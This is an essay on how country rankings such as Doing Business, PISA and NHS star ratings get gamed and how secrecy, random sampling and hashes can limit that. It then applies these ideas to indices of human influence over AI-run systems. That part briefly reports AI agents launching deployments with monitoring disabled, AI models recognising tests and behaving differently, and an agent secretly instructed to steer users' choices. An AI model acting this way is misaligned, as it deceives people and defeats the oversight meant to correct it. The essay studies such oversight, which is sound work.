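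Some of this attention led to action. Countries with committees that used the Doing Business indicators made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, but governments chose whether to have a committee, so the committees may not explain the difference. In India, Modi's government copied the idea by ranking the country's states on a 98-point plan. His finance minister then attacked the chief minister of Bihar during an election campaign because the state had come 21st. An uncertainty interval would have been harder to use in such an attack. The leaders who wrote to the Bank wanted to know how to rise in the rankings rather than how to regulate better. Competition for rank produces both real reform and gaming, and the measured effect of the 2006 rankings on actual rules was small.

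Governments with poor ranks gain the most when a producer stops publishing ranks. China led an effort to remove the rankings from Doing Business. A producer that drops ranks only to avoid disputes with these governments makes its index less useful to their citizens.

Publishing ranks as ranges would keep much of the pressure on countries where the evidence supports it. With the 2018 reading results, the OECD could have said that Mexico and Colombia were the bottom two of the 36 countries, which is as clear as any rank. It would have had to give Germany a range of places in maths, but it had no sound basis for a precise one. To keep some competition among countries in the middle, a producer could also publish the probability that each had improved since the last edition. For country G in the invented index, which gained one point and five places, that probability would be only about two in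 three.

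## How much of the method to publish

A government that wants to rise in an index with little effort needs to know how the producer calculates the scores. Outsiders need the same information to check that the producer calculated them honestly, so any details published for them may also help a government game the index.

A dispute over India's rank depended on this kind of openness. In October 2017 the World Bank announced that India had risen 30 places in Doing Business, from 130th to 100th. The Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (2018) recalculated the rankings with a consistent method and found a gain of only 7 places. A reader who downloaded the data and code then found that the researchers had left out some components, and correcting this reduced the gain to 5 places. The researchers thought new countries in the sample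 explained much of the movement. The World Bank replied that Somalia, which ranked last, was the only country it had added in four years, and that India had made eight reforms in one year. Its point about Somalia is sound, but the reforms do not explain why the gain shrinks so much under a constant method.

Each side could test the other's claims because the scores were public. The experts' answers were not public, and no outsider noticed that staff had altered China's figures in the same edition.

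### Transparency and targetability

Transparency, or how much of its method and data a producer publishes, is different from targetability, or how easily a government can find the small change that improves its ranking most. The two often go together, as they did in Doing Business. In 2015 a think tank sent Bosnia's presidency 14 simple steps for climbing the ranking. According to ESI's *Silly rankings don't help*, the think tank believed that a better rank would not change the business climate but would remove an excuse for delaying Bosnia's progress towards EU membership. Bosnia soon rose from 107th to 79th, but almost all of the rise came from the World Bank revising the previous year's rank to 82nd. The case shows that such a list was easy to draw up, but it is not evidence that following the list worked.

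The World Bank itself also told governments which changes to laws and procedures would raise their scores. Its Independent Evaluation Group found that eight of the ten countries it studied had received this advice in a "reform memorandum". The evaluators reviewed ten of these memos and found many practical recommendations, but few that drew on any source other than the index. Private consultants sold similar help. André Broome, a political economist at the University of Warwick, reports that the American aid agency USAID paid for business-reform projects in at least nine of the 20 European and Central Asian countries whose ranks varied most. The projects cost more than $100 million in total. One in Kosovo aimed for the top 40, which the country reached in the 2018 edition, though other reforms or changes to the index's method may have contributed.

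An index can be transparent and still be hard to target. Suppose a producer publishes its whole formula but takes permit waiting times from a random sample of firms across the country. The government knows that shorter waits will raise its score, but it cannot tell which offices the sampled firms will have used.

Hiding an index's weights does not make it hard to target if the producer publishes every country's topic scores and total, because anyone can use them to work the weights out. An index with ten topics has ten unknown weights, and each country's results supply one equation, so ten countries with sufficiently different scores are enough. Rounding makes the result less exact, but the extra equations in a ranking of 190 countries help compensate. Hiding the weights would work only if the producer also hid the topic scores, and then nobody could check the total.

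### Seven parts that can be open or closed

A producer can decide separately whether to publish the concept it measures, the formula, the raw data, the exact items, the sample, the respondents' identities, and the time of measurement.

| Part | Doing Business | B-READY | V-Dem | PISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Formula | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Raw data | Scores open, experts' answers closed | Partly restricted | Individual ratings open | Pupils' answers open |
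| Exact items | Indicators open | Open | Questions open | Mostly secret |
| Sample | Cities named | Firms drawn at random | Whole countries | Schools known early, pupils drawn late |
| Who answers | Many experts named | Firms' names closed | Coders' names closed | Pupils' names closed |
| Time | Open | Open | Open | Open |

All four producers publish their formulas, so none relies on secret weights. Secret items, random samples and late selection all make it harder to predict which efforts will raise a score. Hiding names has a different purpose, which is to protect people from pressure. Withholding raw data does little against targeting and prevents outsiders from checking the inputs, so the data Doing Business had withheld was among the parts that most needed to be public.

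### When a secret test spreads effort

The economist Edward Lazear studied whether teachers should tell pupils what will be on a test. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares the question to whether police should announce which roads they patrol. Suppose there are n items to learn and the test covers m of them. Learning an item costs V, and failing on a tested item costs K. Pupils will then:

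- learn all n items for a secret test if V < (m/n) × K
- learn the m tested items for an announced test if V < K

The same reasoning applies to an index. Suppose a country has 100 badly run permit offices, and the producer inspects ten of them and scores the country by the percentage that pass. The government loses 20 units of reputation for each bad office the producer finds. If the government doesn't know which offices the producer will visit, it can expect to lose (10/100) × 20 = 2 units for each office it leaves unreformed.

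| Cost of fixing one office | What the government knows | Offices fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | The ten offices | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | The ten offices | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | A list of 39 that includes the ten | 39 | 100 |

When fixing an office is cheap, the government fixes all 100 if the producer keeps its choice of ten secret. When fixing one costs 5, secrecy leaves the government with no motive to fix any, and announcing the ten offices at least gets those fixed. The last row shows a compromise that Lazear's model allows, in which the producer announces a limited pool and draws the ten offices from it. The pool can contain up to mK/V offices, just under 40 here, before the government stops fixing them. Lazear notes that the California Highway Patrol did something similar on the Fourth of July weekend in 2004, when it announced that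 it would look for drunk drivers on 250 miles of one motorway.

Some items are usually harder to learn than others. Lazear also works through an example with 100 items and ten questions, where the effort of learning an item ranges from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.5. If most items are hard to learn, his assumptions imply that pupils learn 2.5 items on average for an announced test and only 0.25 for a secret one. If most are easy, they learn 7.5 for an announced test and 9.75 for a secret one. Secrecy is therefore more promising for governments that can reform easily, or for a producer that can afford many inspections, than for a poor state facing a few checks.

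An index must also measure accurately, which favours secrecy more strongly. In the fourth row, announcing the offices improves ten of them but gives the country a score of 100 even though 90 percent of its offices are still bad. The secret draw gives the correct score of 0. A producer that mainly wants reform could reasonably announce its items, but should not then present the result as a measure of the whole country.

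Secrecy adds little protection to an indicator that is easy to fake. Lazear's model assumes that preparing for the test means really learning, but if the government could make an office look well run for 1 unit instead of reforming it for 5, a secret draw would lead it to fake all 100.

An index producer with a small budget could also pick one topic at random each year and check it thoroughly. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) argue that intermittent crackdowns can be the best strategy in policing, and they find support for this in Belgian traffic data.

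### Uncertain weights and smaller weights

A producer could also leave governments uncertain about how much each indicator will count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an agent who divides effort between two tasks and alone knows which is easier. The agent puts too much effort into the easier task if the weights are known, but if a random draw will decide which task counts more, a cautious agent works on both to reduce risk.

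Suppose a coin toss will decide whether registration time and contract enforcement get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, or the reverse. A government has 50 units of effort, and a point on registration takes 1 unit. If it puts all its effort into registration, its score rises by 45 or by 5, for an average of 25. If a point on contract enforcement takes 1.2 units, it could instead raise both indicators equally and gain 22.7 for certain, which a cautious minister might well prefer. If a point on enforcement takes 5 units, the certain gain is only 8.3, and most ministers would gamble on registration.

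Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy can work better than openness when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other. They also prove that secrecy is always worse if the agent is not cautious enough, if the person setting the rewards already knows which task is easier for the agent, or if balanced effort is not valuable enough. These conditions are discouraging for secrecy in country indices, because registration reform is usually much easier than court reform, and everyone knows it. A minister who has promised a place in the top 50 and is far from it may also welcome a gamble.

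Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, propose a remedy that requires no secrecy, which is to give manipulable data less weight. In their model, what the producer observes is:

x = η + m × β × γ

Here η is the country's true quality, γ is its gaming ability, β is the weight the producer gives to the data, and m is how strongly countries in general respond to incentives. A heavier weight makes gaming more worthwhile. If all governments gamed equally well, gaming would raise every figure by the same amount and the producer could subtract it. The damage comes from differences in gaming ability, because the producer can't tell whether a high figure reflects quality or skilful gaming.

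Frankel and Kartik illustrate this with three weights. A naive producer uses a weight of 1, which was right before anyone gamed the data. A producer that keeps re-estimating the weight as governments respond settles at 0.7. The best weight is about 0.6. If gaming ability is unrelated to true quality and varies just enough to make the re-estimated weight settle at 0.7, the average squared error is 0.87 with a weight of 1, 0.30 with 0.7 and 0.27 with 0.6. Ignoring the data gives an error of 1. Most of the benefit therefore comes from allowing for gaming at all, which lowers the weight from 1 to 0.7.

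The lower weight works only if the producer sticks to it. Once the weight is 0.6, governments game less and the data become more reliable, so a statistician looking at the data would recommend raising the weight to about 0.75. If governments expect the producer to follow that advice, they will resume gaming. The producer can make its commitment to the lower weight credible by publishing the weights in advance, which is a reason to make the formula public.

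### Targets in the English health service

Much of the practical argument for secrecy comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the government gave each hospital trust, and later other NHS organisations, between zero and three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of badly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. According to Bevan and Hood's *Targets, inspections, and transparency* (2004), managers in the first two years knew the government's priorities and key targets but not exactly how it would assess them. In the third year a new regulator responded to demands for transparency by publishing lists of the targets before the year ended.

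In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) collect evidence of how managers gamed targets. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to fall under that limit. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency department waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

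Reported performance also improved. In March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. In emergency departments, the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96 percent in 2004/05, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed reported being seen that quickly. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, so some of the improvement was probably real.

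Bevan and Hood conclude that publishing the targets in real time seems to have made gaming worse, and they recommend more uncertainty. Their evidence shows that managers gamed precise targets, but it does not compare the vaguer years with the later year. Nobody systematically audited the data in either period. Managers knew the key targets even in the vaguer years, so more vagueness about the rest might not have prevented the worst gaming. Random audits of ambulance records would have been a more direct remedy for falsified times, and Bevan and Hood also recommend better auditing.

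### What secrecy costs

Bevan and Hood admit that too much unpredictability produces "fatalistic, lottery playing responses" instead of good management. It also seems unfair to mark a country down for failing a standard nobody told it about. An index producer can avoid most of this unfairness by publishing every standard it might check and keeping secret only which ones it will check, as in an unseen exam with a published syllabus.

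Honest reformers lose more if the standards themselves are secret. The World Bank's evaluators report that Doing Business led governments to act far more often than the Bank's firm-survey assessments did, partly because it specified what to change. Some governments then went further than the index required. Morocco's reform committee, for example, took on new subjects and extended its work to the Marrakesh region, but in Afghanistan the agenda never went beyond the indicators. A precise list of standards helps governments that want better rules as well as those that only want points, so hiding it hurts both.

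Secrets also leak, as the list of schools chosen for PISA did in Uzbekistan. In the permit example with a fixing cost of 5, a government that learned which ten offices the producer would inspect could fix those and score 100. A neighbour with 60 good offices out of 100 and no inside information would score about 60. If everyone knew the ten offices, both countries could score 100, which would be uninformative but less unfair. Broome warns that fuller disclosure of methods would be valuable to consultants who sell advice on rankings. It probably would, but secrecy would make inside information even more valuable, and a producer that also advises governments could sell it.

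The most serious objection to keeping the method secret is that it gives the managers of the organization producing the index more discretion. If the formula were secret, nobody outside the World Bank could detect a scoring change like the one Simeon Djankov brought forward in 2019 to Azerbaijan's disadvantage.

### Publishing after measurement

As a compromise, Bevan and Hood propose making assessment transparent "in process and in retrospect but not in real time". An index producer would publish its rules for choosing items before the assessment, and release the items and data only after governments could no longer react to them.

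This leaves a period in which managers could still change the selection. A hash can prevent them from doing so unnoticed. It is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The World Bank already publishes hashes of the data files behind B-READY's 2025 edition, including restricted ones, so that anyone who later gets access can check that nobody has altered them. A producer could publish the hash of its list of ten offices before the inspections and the list itself afterwards. The file should also contain a long random string, because otherwise a powerful computer could find the list by testing all of the roughly 17 trillion ways to choose ten offices from 100. A hash can't reveal a figure that someone falsified before the hash was computed.

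The producer doesn't need a secret list of cases when measuring something that leaves records. For example, it could hold a public draw of the year's permit applications after the year ends, then trace what happened to each one drawn. Until the draw, there would be no list to leak. Officials could still backdate files, so the producer would need a copy of the register from before the draw, or the applicants' own accounts.

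The compromise works less well when items have to be reused. For instance, publishing all of PISA's questions after each test would break the link between one round and the next. Publishing rules late also does little to prevent gaming. The list of good legal practices hardly changes between editions, so a government that saw it after one edition could copy it in time for the next.

Random selection also makes scores less precise. If half of a country's 100 offices are good, inspecting ten gives a margin of error of about 30 points either way, and inspecting 40 gives about 12. Randomising the weights would be worse, because a country's score could change when nothing in the country had. With 90 points for registration and 50 for contract enforcement, a country would score 86 under one of the weightings in the coin-toss example and 54 under the other. A producer that wants unpredictability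 should therefore keep its weights fixed and public, and draw a large random sample of cases within each topic.

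## Which safeguards carry over to indices of human influence over AI-run systems

Country indices score governments on work that people do, such as issuing permits and running elections. AI systems now do some of that work, and a few researchers want to track how much influence people keep over it. A human-influence index would score each country on how far people still direct and understand what AI-run systems do, and how far they can reverse it.

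In a benefits agency whose AI system drafts decisions, people direct the system if they set its criteria and can change them. They understand it if someone on the staff can explain a refusal without consulting the system. They can reverse its decisions if a claimant who was wrongly refused a benefit gets it before she loses her home. An agency can do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, its staff may be free to cancel any decision but not know which ones are wrong.

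A government that saves money by automating would have a motive to game the index, because a high score could reassure voters. So would an AI company, which would want to reassure regulators.

### Proposed measures and existing data

The idea comes largely from a worry about gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental progress in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, because AI would replace the human work and thought those systems depend on. They propose tracking measures including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. They admit that such measures have no external reference points. Laws were also long and complicated before AI, and a board that votes on a plan drafted by AI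 could describe the decision as its own.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed measures don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. A programmer who has AI write all her code may have more control over what she builds than before.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, say that no widely accepted metrics of human agency exist and propose some based on coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can decide a matter on their own. On a panel of three people and two AI systems that decides by majority, any three members are decisive, and every such group includes at least one person. If a third AI system replaces one of the people, the AI systems can decide alone and the people cannot. Metrics that track the size and make-up of decisive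 coalitions would show that change. If the analyst counts only who formally has a vote, though, the metrics would miss a person who always votes with the AI systems.

The most detailed data come from AI companies and concern their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) lists 14 metrics for this work, including what AI systems may do without approval and how many defects get past different levels of review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from less than 1 percent six months earlier. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic's data on its coding tool suggest that people decide what to build and the AI decides how to build it.

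Other efforts are narrower or less developed, and none scores countries. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found them becoming more common. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "Human Reliance Index" and tests it in a simulation. The index compares how well an AI does alone with how well it does alongside a person. If the AI alone scores 80 and the pair scores 90, the human share is 1 − 80/90, or 0.11. A better AI would lower that share even if the person kept full authority over the outcome, so the index measures how much people add to performance rather than how much control they have.

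### A person approves every decision

Suppose a law requires a person to approve each automated benefit decision. The system drafts 10,000 decisions a month, and one official approves them all in 160 working hours, or about 58 seconds each. The official could click "approve" every time without opening a file, and the share of decisions with human approval would still be 100 percent. The agency would get full marks on an index that used this share as an indicator.

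*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, deals with rules of this kind. It lists several mistaken assumptions, including that the people overseeing a system have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override it. They may also lack the skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee a system through practice, and that AI now does the tasks that gave them that practice.

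Some measures already rely on what organisations promise. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) examines companies partly by searching their documents for phrases such as "human approval required" and "final authority". A company could improve its score on such a measure by editing a policy document, just as a government could improve its Doing Business score by issuing a decree.

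AI systems at AI companies do too much work for people to realistically approve all of it. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's own reports that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Spending one minute on each of 50 million transcripts would take about 21,000 full-time reviewers. A company under a strict approval rule would probably hire far fewer and let them approve work without properly checking it.

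There is some evidence that people defer to AI even on matters they are supposed to judge for themselves. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant had an AI agent with a secret instruction to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the effect is unclear.

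An index could measure how often people overrule the system, as *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests for software operations. But a rate close to zero may mean that officials don't read the system's decisions or that the system makes few mistakes. A manager can also raise the rate by telling staff to overturn trivial decisions.

Planted errors are more informative. The index producer slips cases with a known mistake into the official's queue and counts how many the official catches. It can also measure how many real mistakes the agency reverses before they do lasting harm. The figures for these three agencies are invented:

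| Agency | Decisions with human approval | Planted errors caught by people | Wrong decisions reversed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an official reads every file | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| B: an official clicks "approve" | 100% | 2% | 15% |
| C: staff check a tenth of files, and appeals are quick | 10% | 8% | 85% |

A and B score the same on the approval count, and C scores far lower. On the other two measures, people have more influence in C than in B, even though most of C's decisions take effect without anyone looking at them.

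Whether a decision is reversed in time depends on three delays, which Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding together: from the action to the alarm, from the alarm to human review, and from review to correction. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not stop until 2.5 hours after that. An index that counted prompt reviews would have scored this incident as a success. Delays of 10, 5 and 20 days add up to 35 days, which is too long for a benefit claimant whose rent is due in 30.

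Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An index producer could test this with a drill in which an agency switches off its AI system for a week and staff decide the cases themselves. If staff could decide only a tenth of the cases, a legal right to switch the system off would be of little use.

### Planted errors and secret tests

Outcome indicators made country indices harder to game where faking a result was harder than making a real improvement. Results from planted-error tests are hard to fake because the producer writes the cases and knows the right answers. Regulators in the United States already require similar tests. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

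A reviewer can catch every planted error by flagging every case, so the producer also has to count false alarms:

score = share of planted errors flagged − share of sound cases flagged

Someone who flags 30 percent of all cases at random scores zero, while someone who flags 60 percent of the planted errors and 5 percent of the sound cases scores 55 points.

The test must also separate the errors people catch from those other AI systems catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted errors that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors stop 95 of 100 errors and the reviewers miss the other five, only 5 percent get through, which looks excellent even though the reviewers caught none. That figure is useful for safety, but to measure human influence, the producer would have to send some planted errors straight to the reviewers.

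As in PISA, the test works only if those taking it cannot prepare for the particular questions. A large secret pool of cases would help here too, and AI should make it cheaper to write thousands of varied ones. Delivery is the weak point, because someone inside the agency or company normally has to insert the cases and could warn the reviewers. If the law allowed it, the producer could instead submit invented claims through the public website, as an ordinary claimant would.

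The number of cases is also a constraint. With 200 planted errors and a catch rate of 60 percent, the margin of error is about 7 points. An office that handles 500 cases a month would notice 200 false ones. Planting ten a month would be less noticeable and would give a margin of about 9 points after a year.

AI models and human reviewers sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so results may look better than everyday practice. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that planted errors tend to be the kinds people expect. They also don't reveal failures that come after the error is found, as when an organisation responds slowly or does nothing for fear of legal liability. The time to correction captures some of these failures.

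Results from planted defects can be checked against real ones. Chan and colleagues suggest examining past AI-produced work to see what share had defects and how closely people had reviewed it. But the record contains only the defects that someone found, so if reviewers get worse at spotting mistakes, the recorded defect rate can fall while the true rate rises.

Human understanding needs a different test. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors pick a piece of an AI company's research and question the people responsible for it, who may not use AI during the session. At least one of them must be able to explain each key aspect, including the design and how the code behaves. They don't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field understands. Because the auditors choose the work,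 staff can't prepare only their best project. Staff may still study a project between learning of the audit and attending it, which would raise their grade without showing that anyone understood the work when they approved it. Shorter notice would give them less time to do this.

### Asking the people affected

Surveys of firms were a good check on Doing Business because managers knew how long they had waited and the government did not collect their answers. People affected by AI-run systems often lack that kind of first-hand knowledge. A woman whose benefit claim is refused may not know whether a person or a machine refused it, but she does know whether she managed to speak to someone who could change the decision and how long that took. Surveys should ask about those things.

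User satisfaction is a poor substitute for a measure of influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential to disempower them. An index that rewarded user satisfaction could therefore reward a loss of influence.

Professionals may also be wrong about their own independence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. In another study, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid, and the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the aid. Neither study involved today's AI, but both are reasons to test how much the system influences officials instead of asking them.

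Indirect questioning helps when people know the truth but are afraid to tell it. An official who approves files unread knows it and may well fear dismissal, so a list experiment could include the item "I approved a recommendation without reading the file". But the method needs large samples. The estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 points in a national survey of 2,000 caseworkers, and about 51 points in a company with 50 reviewers, which is too wide to be useful. The method also can't detect influence on people who, like the estate agents, don't know they have been influenced.

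AI creates a new problem for any survey conducted online. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, cite research showing that language models can reproduce voting decisions and survey responses. The same ability lets someone fill an online panel with invented respondents, whether to collect the fee or to move a score. If 40 percent of real claimants can reach a person, but a fifth of the answers come from software that says "yes" 90 percent of the time, the survey will report:

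0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50 percent

A larger online sample would not correct this. Sending interviewers to randomly chosen addresses is safer but costs much more. Independent surveys for country indices needed protection from the government, and surveys about human influence over AI-run systems also need some proof that the respondents are real people.

### When the coders are language models

V-Dem's expert panels resist a single bad coder because the others' errors are mostly independent. Language models would be a cheaper replacement and will rate every country. Weidmann and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 answer 53 of V-Dem's questions about 171 countries for 2023. This cost less than €150, while they estimate that human coders would have cost tens of thousands of euros. Both models are now old, but the experiment clearly demonstrates the problem with replacing the experts.

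| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with V-Dem's ratings | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Average difference from V-Dem, in steps on the answer scale | −0.28 | +0.5 |
| Countries rated lower than V-Dem rated them | about 80% | few |
| Countries rated higher than V-Dem rated them | about 20% | 97% |

Both models came close to the experts on countries where the experts agreed. The models differed most on the countries that experts found hard, which is where a producer would most want help. Because nobody knows the true level of democracy, the differences don't prove the models wrong. But the two models can't both be right, and nobody could have predicted which way each would lean.

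Averaging the GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 scores reduced the difference from V-Dem to about 0.1 of a step, because the models' differences (−0.28 and +0.5) happened to be in opposite directions. Averaging two models that both leaned like Llama-3.1 would have left scores about half a step too high. A producer that switched from GPT-4o to Llama-3.1 between editions would have raised the average country's score by nearly 0.8 of a step even if no country had changed. The producer would have to keep one model version fixed or rerun old years whenever it changed models, and keep enough human coders to measure each model's bias.

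Running the same model many times does not create a panel. If the errors of any two coders have a correlation of ρ, then n coders carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If copies of one model have a correlation of 0.9 and people have a correlation of 0.1, which are invented but plausible values, then 100 copies are worth about 1.1 independent coders and five people are worth about 3.6. V-Dem's statistical model would treat the copies' agreement as evidence of accuracy, just as it would with a bribed majority.

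Panels of human experts are now vulnerable too, because five experts who work alone and whose names are kept secret can still all ask the same chatbot the same question. A government that could not identify them might still try to influence the chatbot's answers by flooding the internet with flattering material about itself. Nothing in these sources shows that any government has done this. An index's producer could ask experts for the evidence behind a few randomly chosen ratings, which would at least make copying a chatbot's answers more work.

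A language model used to rate systems for an index of human influence over AI might be rating its own maker's systems or ones much like itself. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, and AI raters could likewise share blind spots with the systems they rate. Independent human raters are also hard to find. V-Dem can draw on academics who study a country from outside its government, whereas many of the people who know how a company's AI systems work are its employees or own its shares.

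### One scale for different countries

Experts need a common scale for human influence even more than for press freedom, since "meaningful oversight" is vaguer than "occasional killings". *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that patterns of delegation to AI vary across cultures, professions and institutions. An expert in a country where most offices use AI may consider a 58-second review normal and rate it adequate.

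Anchoring vignettes could correct for differences in how coders use the rating scale. Coders everywhere could rate the same invented agency, where an official sees the AI system's recommendation, has one minute to decide, and must write a justification only when she disagrees. As with country indices, this works only if all coders understand the vignette the same way and each judges real cases by the standard they applied to it. Details such as the official's time, authority and access to the file should help coders understand the vignette the same way, but a coder with a stake in the real system may judge it more generously than the invented one.

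Coders' standards will also shift quickly. If they rate the same vignettes every year, a rise in their ratings will show that they have come to expect less, because the agencies described have not changed.

A rough common scale for companies already exists, with six levels from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent comes from this scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI uses the same list of research tasks but publishes how often its agents succeed instead of how autonomous they are. The two companies' figures therefore can't be compared.

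Even with perfect data, a single score might not make sense. Agency A in the earlier example catches far more errors than agency C, but C reverses slightly more of its wrong decisions in time. Which agency leaves people with more influence depends on the weight given to each measure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a similar point in a formal comparison of ways to measure power. One of these, a dominance order, ranks one situation above another only when the comparison is clear-cut. It avoids arbitrary weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked and so cannot support a single index on its own.

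Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the capabilities of AI systems with society's capacity to control them, and concede that neither has an agreed single-number measure. Deciding which kinds of influence count is also a value judgement. If appeals were quick, some people would accept an efficient agency that nobody understands, and others would not.

This limits what uncertainty intervals can do. They suited PISA because they mostly described sampling error. An index producer can also calculate sampling error for planted errors, but it cannot calculate an interval for a disagreement about what influence means. It can instead publish the measures separately, each with its own interval, and state that one country is ahead of another only when the first is at least as good on every measure and clearly better on one. By that rule A and C are both ahead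 of B, and the producer does not have to rank A against C.

### Who holds the records

Keeping part of a method secret worked best when the producer published its standards, chose the cases at random afterwards, and could trust the records. Records could be easier to trust with AI than with people. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems' extensive logs make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. A producer could take a daily hash of an agency's log, then draw 400 decisions at random after the year ended and inspect them closely. The agency would not know which decisions to tidy up, and if it changed an entry later, the log would no longer match its hash.

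A random sample of logged decisions will miss any that nobody logged. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. At a benefits agency, the index's producer could look for unlogged decisions by comparing the number of logged decisions with the number of letters claimants received. AI companies' internal work leaves fewer such records outside the company.

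AI probably also makes published scoring rules easier to exploit. Under Doing Business, governments needed committees, consultants or a World Bank memo to find the easiest ways to raise their scores. An official can now give a language model the whole handbook and the country's laws and ask for the smallest set of amendments that would raise the score. B-READY's 1,200 indicators are less of an obstacle to a model than to human readers. If AI does have this effect, rule indicators should count for less than they did, and randomly chosen cases should count for more.

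The producer's independence matters most and is the condition furthest from being met. The World Bank depended on the governments it scored for money and support, and the producer of a human-influence index would depend on AI companies for the data itself. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies' disclosures of how much work they have handed to AI are voluntary, sporadic and based on the companies' own metrics. They also describe an outside assessment of Anthropic, the most extensive to date, in which redactions covered most of the decisive evidence and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

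A company's interests can distort the figures it publishes in either direction. Anthropic publishes useful data on how people use its models, including "observed exposure", an estimate of how far AI use has spread across the tasks of each occupation. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) cautions that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. The same company might prefer to stress to a regulator how much people still decide. Readers therefore can't correct its figures by assuming they always lean one way.

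Outside evaluators share some of this dependence. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that offends a company may lose its access. Bodkin and colleagues would place independent auditors inside the companies and halt the affected work when staff fail an audit. The threat of a halt would give a company strong reason both to take audits seriously and to want a lenient auditor. The auditors would therefore need a legal right of access and protection from pay cuts by the company.

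Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. This protects trade secrets, but a total can't show that one company is gaming its figures. In a country index, the government collecting the data would also be scored on it, so an outside body would need to draw the samples.

### Doubts about the premise

Some critics doubt that human influence is likely to decline in the way such an index would measure. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the force that drives history. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss of influence worse but none that slows it, and describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects conflict, political movements and changes of attitude to redirect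 or even reverse the process.

There is good reason not to design an index on the assumption that human influence is declining. An index that counted only the spread of AI would almost certainly show human influence falling, whether or not people were losing any. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. Results on planted-error tests, reversal times and shutdown drills can all improve as AI spreads, so they could count against the theory that human influence falls as AI spreads, as well as for it.

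Jedlička also cites the idea that economic indices can help create the reality they are supposed to measure. A human-influence index might do the same, for better or worse. Governments that wanted a good score could create real ways to appeal AI decisions, or they could hire thousands of people to approve those decisions without reviewing them.

Another doubt is that what an index can measure may be far from the original fear. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who said that warning thresholds for automated research become more "decoupled" from the risk behind them as they become more concrete. Similarly, a benefits agency can catch most planted errors in a country whose parliament no longer understands the laws it passes, and planted-error tests are much harder to run on a parliament.
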